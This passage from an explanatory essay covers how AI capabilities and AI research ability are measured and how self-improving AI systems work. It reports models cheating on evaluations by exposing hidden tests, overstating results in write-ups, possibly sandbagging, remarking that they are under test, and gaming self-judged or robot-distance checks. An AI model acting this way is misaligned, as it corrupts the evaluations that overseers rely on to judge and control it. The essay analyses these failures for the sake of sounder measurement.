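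The logarithmic scale explains the difference. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be double what it should be. All the points on the chart would move up by the same amount, and the line through them would be just as steep. Only an error that varies with task length can change the steepness. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and METR's public data can't rule this out.

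ErnestScribbler varied the human times but kept METR's tasks, and the choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models hadn't changed. So a threshold such as "a horizon of 40 hours" depends on the least reliable part of the measurement. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals a little over four months of progress. Whether that matters depends on how long the precautions take to set up.

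Horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth there but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A week-long horizon in software is therefore poor evidence that AI is human-level in general. It is better evidence of how well AI can do AI research, since much of that research is software work.

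### Composite scores and consistency

Planners who want one number for general ability often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Simply averaging the scores would not work because few models have been tested on every benchmark, and 40% on one may be a greater achievement than 90% on another.

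Epoch solves this by fitting S-curves again. Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half, and a more capable model should score higher. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one. The scores of a third model tested on both show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, which puts the first two models on the same scale.

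Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The units are arbitrary, but the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

METR's method and Epoch's look mathematically similar, but METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, while Epoch infers it from how well models do. Epoch's index, the ECI, therefore includes no human results. A score of 174 is higher than 169, but the index doesn't identify a human-level score. This makes the ECI useful for comparing models or noticing that progress has sped up, but of little use as a test of human parity unless someone also puts people through the same benchmarks.

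A high composite score also need not translate into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Sol, but thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that several other tests showed substantial differences between them. OpenAI put only Astra above its "High" threshold for self-improvement, so the composite would have been a poor way to tell which of the two needed extra precautions.

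Most benchmarks also give a model credit for a correct answer even if it can't answer correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) to look at the failures. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

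If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, it would score 97% whether it was graded on one try or on getting every repeated try right. A large drop between the two scores means that many of the failures are scattered across questions the model usually gets right. Small error rates add up over repeated tries, as they do over long tasks, so a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try has only an 86% chance of getting five in a row right. Scattered errors make planning harder because nobody can list the tasks to keep away from the AI. People can often catch these errors by running the task several times and comparing the answers, but this doesn't catch an error that the model makes every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

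### Tests of AI research itself

None of these figures separately measures the ability to make better AI. OpenAI has a set of tests for that ability. It revised the set in July 2026 because one old test had saturated and another contained some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that family of models, describes the new set.

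The first test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The model receives the code and logs from a failed experiment and has to find the cause. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of greater research ability because it often involves searching through a lot of information without needing new infrastructure. GPT-5.6 could solve only some of the difficult problems. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 78.05% (32 of 41).

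In the second test, the model writes a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. The kernel must produce the same output as a reference version and run faster on OpenAI's own hardware. Faster kernels make training and everyday use cheaper, so an AI that writes them contributes directly, if modestly, to its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its family, did well on this test.

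Two further tests cover the two main stages of making a language model. For small-model training, the AI gets one H100 (a powerful graphics chip) and a working program that trains a small language model, and tries to reach the same quality in less time. Its score is the fraction of the original time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

A score of 100% would mean training a model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI reported substantial gains for GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5 but warned that success on such a small scale does not show an ability to design and run the training of a leading model. thezvi calls the later improvement by GPT-6.2 Astra on this test a huge jump.

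The post-training test gives the AI five hours and one H100 GPU to improve the score of a base model (one with no post-training) on a given benchmark. There are twelve combinations of three base models and four benchmarks. The AI scores 0 if it makes no improvement and 1 if it matches the developers' own post-trained version of the model. For example, if the base model gets 20% on a benchmark, the developers' version gets 60% and the AI's version gets 45%, the AI scores 25/40, or 0.625. GPT-5.6 scored higher than its predecessor but tended to fall back on a narrow set of strategies.

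The last of the five has 72 problems, many from public machine-learning competitions. The AI trains a model for each problem, and OpenAI ranks the result against a set of strong solutions.

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure a model's judgement about what to try. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill wouldn't be mistaken for good judgement. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

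Models did much worse on other tests from the same few months. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had answered but not yet published the answers to. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

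METR has tried to express the comparison in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

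The AI models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. METR put their expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote good kernels in July but recovered less than a sixth of the gain from a human-devised training method in Epoch's test. These results can both be accurate because the tasks differ. A kernel has a known purpose, and the model can run it, time it and try again within minutes. Someone inventing a training method doesn't know which part of the existing method is worth changing, or whether a better one exists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similarly uneven success rates for the company's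 own work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Results also depend heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's small-model test and METR's speedrun pose the same kind of problem, but OpenAI's baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement, since people have already cut its time by 72%. METR's models started from a record set in March 2026, after volunteers had spent almost two years removing every inefficiency they could find. A model that knows the standard tricks could do very well on OpenAI's test but barely improve the speedrun record. For planning, the speedrun is probably closer to the situation of a leading AI company, whose researchers have already used the standard tricks. OpenAI's test is more like a new project with a neglected codebase.

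Epoch compared its models with a human method that was already known to work. People presumably tried many other ideas too, most of which would have done worse. The speedrun contributors told METR that most of their hours went into ideas that failed. So achieving 15% of the gain does not make GPT-5.6 Sol 15% as good as a researcher. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same problem and budget. *TasteVal* did recruit people for its comparison, and it used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. That is an unusually high bar, which makes its result impressive, but the result covers only eight tasks that somebody had already formulated, with the programming taken care of.

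The results of Kirgis and colleagues differ from all of these because experts judged the finished research. An agent can choose each experiment sensibly and still reach an answer that specialists don't believe. The study covered only two questions, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Separate scores for each skill are again more useful than a total, because an AI that is excellent at writing kernels but weak at inventing methods could still make its successors cheaper to train.

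### How measurements go wrong

A test estimates a model's ability from which tasks it can do and which it can't. If the model can do nearly all of them, the test is saturated and can't set a reliable upper limit on the estimate. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the exact figure literally for this reason. Cotra added that METR has fewer very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they would take people. By May, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

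Saturation usually shows as a confidence interval that stretches upwards, or as a cluster of models with nearly the same high score. Scoring can also cause it. In OpenAI's post-training test, an AI that far exceeds the developers' own version gets the same score of 1 as an AI that just matches it, so the test cannot detect superhuman post-training. The obvious remedy is harder tasks, but these are expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, having three people attempt a single 100-hour task would cost $45,000, and one or two of them might fail.

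Contamination means that the answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. Epoch ran into this when two newer models took its invention test. They did better, but the human method was already in their training data, so the test only measured whether they could carry out a published idea, which they did not fully manage. A typical sign of contamination is that a model does well on problems from before its training data ends and noticeably worse on similar ones from afterwards. Evaluators try to prevent it by keeping tasks private, as METR does, or by using material that was never public, such as OpenAI's bugs. Outsiders then can't inspect the tasks and have to trust that they are sound.

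Cheating has probably done the most visible damage. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model had, for example, hidden code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests it would later have to pass. In another task it extracted concealed source code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. The horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

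| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the goal is to measure how much useful work the model would do. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts also affects the result, since it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes credits the model for a skill the test wasn't meant to measure, though the ability to find flaws in a test environment is itself a reason for concern.

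METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems reasonable, but it means that the test METR designed for the purpose contributed little to the conclusion. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

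The rate of cheating also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating attempts in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on cybersecurity tasks, slightly fewer than the 15% it found for GPT-5.5. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of instructions can affect the rate. Evaluators search the records of each run using other AI models and keywords, then read the suspicious records, so all these percentages include only the cheating they noticed.

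A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For a company with a safety threshold, this is worse than cheating, because it makes a model look safer than it is, whereas cheating tends to make it look too capable. Sandbagging is also much harder to detect, since a model that holds back gives the same wrong answers as one that doesn't know. One indirect sign researchers look for is a surprising jump in the model's score after a little extra training on the task, which suggests that it already had the ability.

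Another is disagreement between tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and held back, whether or not it did so consciously. That may be right, but two tests of the same field, whether biology or AI research, can also disagree for reasons unrelated to a model holding back.

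Evaluators also check whether a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming by AI systems, found such remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model could be noticing tests less often, or it could equally be noticing them without mentioning it.

Scores can be too low even when no one intends them to be. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the abstract puzzles mentioned earlier, places an AI in an unfamiliar game without instructions. People solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning. A planner who saw only the first figure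 would place Astra well below people on this test. The standard rules exist to compare different companies' models fairly, but for judging whether a system has reached a threshold, the whole-system approach is again safer, because a company would use the best setup for its own research.

The remaining problem affects nearly every benchmark in this field. Test designers prefer tasks with answers that a program can check, because the results are then easy to verify and hard to dispute. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists what this leaves out of METR's original suite, namely tasks that need value judgements, involve other agents, have serious consequences for mistakes, or must be done with limited resources. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is too harsh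 a judgement of the benchmark, since much real software work does have checkable results, but METR's own follow-up supports the basic complaint. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of their work than when automatic tests scored it.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the trends increasingly overstate what AI can do on real research. The gap may be widening because developers train models on the kind of tasks that benchmarks test. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for success, works best when a program can check the answer. Training and benchmarks therefore both concentrate on checkable work, where scores can rise quickly while other abilities lag.

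METR's November suite includes two tasks meant to correct for this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are slow to score and depend on the scorers' opinions, so their results can't be charted as cleanly as the time horizon.

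How much this bias matters depends on which part of AI research a planner is worried about. A test of kernel writing misses very little if it checks that the kernel's output is correct and measures how fast it runs. Choosing a research direction is far harder to test, because months can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

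## Choosing a method of self-improvement and finding the ability it needs

How much of that judgement an AI needs depends on the method of self-improvement. A program that makes random changes to code and keeps whatever runs faster needs none, while an AI that designs its own successor needs a lot. To compare methods, a planner can ask what the system changes, what stays fixed, what ability it needs to start and what researchers have shown. The evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether a change is an improvement, often matters as much as the AI.

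A system can also get better at its task without getting better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine two systems, A and B, that both score zero on a test. B is easier to improve, so any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, even though the two improvers are equally good. Researchers can avoid this mistake with a swap test, in which they give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, then compare the results.

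Few researchers do this. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 64 of which appeared after the start of September 2026. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 ran the whole process at least twice and checked each outcome outside the loop. The 22% figure is approximate because an AI assistant did most of the classifying. A person also classified a sample and disagreed with the assistant 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases.

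### Proving that a rewrite helps

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest evaluator more than 20 years ago. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It may do so only after proving a theorem, which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, summarise in a sentence. As a formula, it is roughly

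expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of not rewriting

Utility here means success at whatever goal the builders chose. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find if it kept searching, so the theorem also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. New code that is worse at finding later improvements lowers the left-hand side. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single proof therefore covers improvement, improvement of the improver and every level above. A Gödel machine that made a rewrite would not need a swap test.

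The builders supply the goal and a set of axioms describing the hardware, the environment and the code. The machine only needs to be able to prove theorems, and doesn't need other abilities such as conversation. In theory, even a crude program that lists all possible proofs in order would be enough, though it might run for an extremely long time before finding a useful one.

AI has become very good at proving theorems. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. But that conjecture is a precise mathematical statement, while "This change to the training code will make the next model better at programming" is a prediction about how an enormous network will behave on work nobody has seen yet. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which such a prediction would follow. Zhang and colleagues also prove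 that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. The Gödel machine avoids this problem by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements, so it would pass over many good ones. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, describes the approach as extremely difficult in practice. No one has used it to improve a modern AI system.

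### Rewriting the scaffold

Most later systems replace the proof with a test. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman, Lorch, Mackey and Kalai presented in 2024, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then run the improver on itself, and the language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

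STOP offers unusually direct evidence about the ability a method needs, because it tested the same loop with different models. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, according to *Dalek* (2026). The minimum for this loop was therefore somewhere around GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes and scored 27% on the ten-domain AGI test described earlier. That is far below human level by almost any definition. STOP also ran one of the four swap tests, comparing its original and improved improvers on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues record the result as mixed because it depended on the model.

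A system below the minimum ability can still benefit if something else does the editing. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) distinguishes capable coding agents, which can diagnose and patch their own scaffolds, from small or specialised agents, which need a separate coding model to do it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, is a programming agent that edits its own code. It scores its versions on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of them, including mediocre ones, because these may have excellent descendants. To make a new version, it picks a parent from the archive based on each candidate's score and number of existing descendants. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

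These benchmarks measure programming, which reflects the ability to improve only if better programmers are also better at editing themselves. That seems plausible because the agent is a program, but later work cited by Chen and colleagues found that an agent's own score can diverge from how well its descendants do. "Darwin Gödel Machine" also compares the system with a version whose improver stayed fixed, and letting the improver change helped. This still isn't a swap test, because the two runs ended up working on different agents.

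Gains in this area often shrink outside the tasks that produced them. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a related system, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used to choose changes. On two other benchmarks, the same scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, each less than a third of its gain on the original 60 tasks. *Dalek* also cites a comparison in which automatic scaffold rewriting did not consistently beat letting the model spend more effort on each problem, when both had equal feedback and computing power.

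AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built at the company Weco AI, has stronger safeguards against this. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target score or improving another agent's prompts. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and past grades and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent attempts all the tasks on a fixed budget, so it can't score higher just by using more resources. It sees one set of scores while it works, but its grade comes from hidden data. If that grade is the best so far, the rewrite replaces the old version.

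Over eight days in the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other runs kept two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence, however. Chen and colleagues calculate how many changes a loop would accept if all its proposals were useless and scores differed only by luck. The first proposal would beat the original half the time. The next would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. For 99 proposals, the expected number of apparent improvements is

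1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Seven is slightly above that, and the other two runs are below it. The more convincing evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the staff-built one on four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. One of these was weather forecasting, which none of the original tasks involved.

The accepted changes look like sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one maintained several approaches and switched between them when progress stalled. The final agent also summarised its history instead of rereading all of it, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. But one new rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed the agent's choice.

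Weco's staff-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did the rewriting throughout the main run, while the agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. So the run shows a fixed agent improving similar ones, which is less recursive than the paper's title suggests. Srikanth and colleagues tested the recursive part separately by having an agent discovered halfway through the run do the rewriting. They compared it with the staff-built agent, running each three times from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the staff-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

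### Training on self-generated data

A system can also improve by generating its own training examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from random weights. The rules and the learning procedure stayed fixed, and the result of each game served as the evaluator. AlphaZero needed no ability to start, and it surpassed every human player. As it got stronger, its practice games got better, so its gains fed back into training. But it got no better at designing learning procedures, and its skill was useless outside those games.

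Language has no equivalent of a final score, so Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), which Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, scores each update by testing what the model learned from it. The model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the training procedure rewards the kind of notes that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% when it also trained on notes written before the reward training, and 47.0% with notes written afterward. That was slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. A model with only seven billion weights thus got better, in a narrow sense, at producing its own updates. But people still designed the procedure that rewarded the notes, and learning new passages tended to damage what the model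 had learned from earlier ones.

*Harness-S* (2026) groups SEAL with self-rewarding models, which judge their own outputs. Self-judging removes the need for outside answers, but a model can learn to produce answers that the judge accepts even though they are wrong. In a self-play study by Zhou (2026), described by Chen and colleagues, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so a second AI judge might not have helped.

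Gains can shrink even when feedback is reliable. ECG-RSI, a system that revises its own training data for reading heart traces, cut its error rate on the cases it used for feedback from 39.63% to 21.33% in three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Zhang and colleagues also discuss model collapse, in which successive models trained on each other's output lose variety. In the experiments they cite, even a small proportion of model-generated data could start the collapse. Keeping only the outputs that pass an independent check helps, but it requires someone to provide that check.

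MetaRSI, a 2026 system that modifies data and training pipelines, has the clearest evidence of a better improver. It applied the original improver to one copy of a system and an updated improver to another, with equal budgets and sealed data. The updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. The difference is impressive, but it comes from one comparison on coding and on science questions with definite answers, and it doesn't show whether another update would have the same effect. The later improver also did better in the other two swap tests. One of these was on MASS, whose overall gains were in scores given by AI judges and did not appear on two benchmarks with automatic tests.

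### Searching for algorithms and chip code

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, improves other programs without changing its own code or weights. Language models suggest edits to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. The program can be one that Google uses to make AI. One search sped up a kernel by 23%, which cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. Genewein and colleagues also mention its faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and its improvements to circuits in production chips.

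The models need to write plausible code and occasionally produce a useful idea. They don't need to identify the good ideas, because the test does that almost perfectly. This is probably the easiest kind of self-improvement to start, and AlphaEvolve used it commercially with models well short of human-level AI.

A 1% saving is small. The computation needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, and it would take roughly 110 separate savings of 1% to equal one year of that progress. That many is conceivable, since much of the usual progress also comes from small changes, but the easy ones will run out. The saving also improves the next Gemini only if Google uses it to make the model better, and it isn't evidence that AlphaEvolve got better at searching.

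### Carrying out the research behind a successor

A-Evolve-Training gives AI agents a larger part of the job. *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* (UA.News, citing Live Science) reports that the system tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion weights and used each round's results to plan the next. The model's benchmark results improved slightly over four rounds. The loop used a public leaderboard for feedback. Chen and colleagues report that its development score reached record highs without improving the outside target, and that A-Evolve-Training's makers don't interpret the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

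Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes a result Anthropic reported after giving AI agents an unsolved safety problem, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents came close to solving it in over 800 hours of combined work, about ten times what two people work in a 40-hour week. That would be an excellent result for any research team, but people had chosen the problem for the agents.

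By September 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not yet reached the point where an AI designs and develops its successor entirely on its own.

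Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak in June that people still decided which part of the code to improve and that AI was not good enough at evaluating its own results. Yang considered this second problem, verification, the real gap. If an AI can't tell whether its new design is better, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

Models have improved since then, and Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency at choosing experiments in *TasteVal* suggests that their judgement about what to try is improving too. But agents still waste effort in ways a good researcher would notice. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark where agents improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended on a worse one.

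Designing a successor also requires judging which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, whether a surprising result is a mistake, and when to abandon a direction. These are research skills, so the method needs something close to expert ability at AI research, though not obviously at anything else. No published test shows that a successor designed this way is better than its predecessor at designing the next one.

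### Improving the hardware supply chain

Better chips make every other method cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware manufacturing have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades. AI can already help design chips, as AlphaEvolve's circuits show. The evaluator for those circuits is software that checks whether each one still behaves correctly, so designing them this way needs little more than the search for kernels does.

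To make the chips, someone has to build factories and run and repair machines, and the only conclusive test of a new manufacturing process is to manufacture something. Schmidhuber expects the true leap in intelligence to come when robots can operate the tools and machines that only people can operate now, because they could then build more robots. This method of self-improvement would require the general physical ability that several definitions of AGI leave out.

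Current robots are poor at judging even simple improvements. In Wang (2026), AI agents developed robot skills over 123 rounds. They kept only changes that passed several tests, yet the robot never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object passed the robot if it came within a set distance, and the agents learned to stop exactly at that distance. People made about two repairs to the scaffold for every skill change the system accepted. No one has shown AI improving a hardware supply chain from end to end, with or without robots.

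### Why a method can start below human level

These methods need such different amounts of ability mainly because they differ in their evaluators and in the resources each trial takes. AIDE² discarded 92 of its 99 proposals, which was tolerable because each failure wasted only one test.

Suppose that 7% of an AI's proposals are real improvements and that the evaluator always recognises them. The AI then needs about 14 trials per improvement (1 / 0.07). An improvement costs about $1,400 if each trial costs $100, and about $140 million if each trial is a $10 million training run. When trials are that expensive, the AI should choose them more carefully.

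An evaluator that makes mistakes might accept 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would accept 63 of the 70 good ones and about 47 of the 930 others, so more than 40% of the accepted changes would be useless or harmful. An AI can compensate by making better proposals or by recognising the bad ones itself, but both require more ability.

So an AI does not need general human-level ability to begin improving itself. When trials take little time and compute and the evaluator is reliable, an AI that is right only occasionally can make progress, as GPT-4 did in STOP. People supplied human-level ability by writing the loop, choosing the tasks and building the evaluator, which is a good reason not to call these systems autonomous. But a company that uses such a system will have people to do those jobs, so the need for them is a poor reason to put off planning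 until AI reaches human level.

### Classifying the systems

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers proposed a scale for how much of this work AI does. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises it, has five levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
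3. AI decides what to learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after deployment.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, improvements must also last beyond a single task and pass to successors, so a chatbot correcting one answer doesn't count as self-improvement.

The researchers placed 491 papers on this scale, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Those 29 papers don't establish that Level 5 has arrived, because the levels describe what a system is in charge of, and a system can be in charge of its improvement process and make it worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence for it. People can still set the goals and veto releases at Level 5.

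The levels of an older scale by Roman Yampolskiy, which Zhang and colleagues use, do depend on whether the changes work. Self-modification alters code without necessarily improving it, as when some computer viruses change their code to avoid detection. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong RSI. MetaRSI's swap test, which came about two months after their paper first appeared, is a step toward strong RSI, but a single comparison is weak evidence against their finding.

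Zhang and colleagues argue that complete autonomous RSI may require the introspection described earlier. They start from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which can build a copy of itself only because it includes a tape that describes its working machinery. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result about computable functions, guarantees that a program can likewise obtain its own description. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, evaluates the outcome and rewrites its own code.

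A language model on its own falls short because it lacks full access to its own weights. It also does limited computation for each piece of text, which restricts how much of itself it could simulate.

The theorem shows that an introspective program can exist, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from claims about real models. Self-improvement may not need such a program. AIDE² improved a scaffold without any access to the model's weights, and it could read the whole scaffold because a scaffold is ordinary code. People also design language models without being able to read their own brains. An AI might need introspection to rewrite its own weights in place, but there is no obvious reason it would need more introspection than people do to design a successor.

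### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments such as A-Evolve-Training are a convincing route to full RSI. As UA.News reports, he points out that systems in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved themselves through feedback for decades. An AI that does research by itself, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world would be far harder to build.

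Bentley is right about the distance, since no experiment described here covers more than part of that list and the AIDE² attempt to show a better improver was inconclusive. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that efforts to have models train new models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, replies that companies are now much closer to bigger leaps, and cites the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does. That share measures the amount of work AI does, which can grow without any creative leap.

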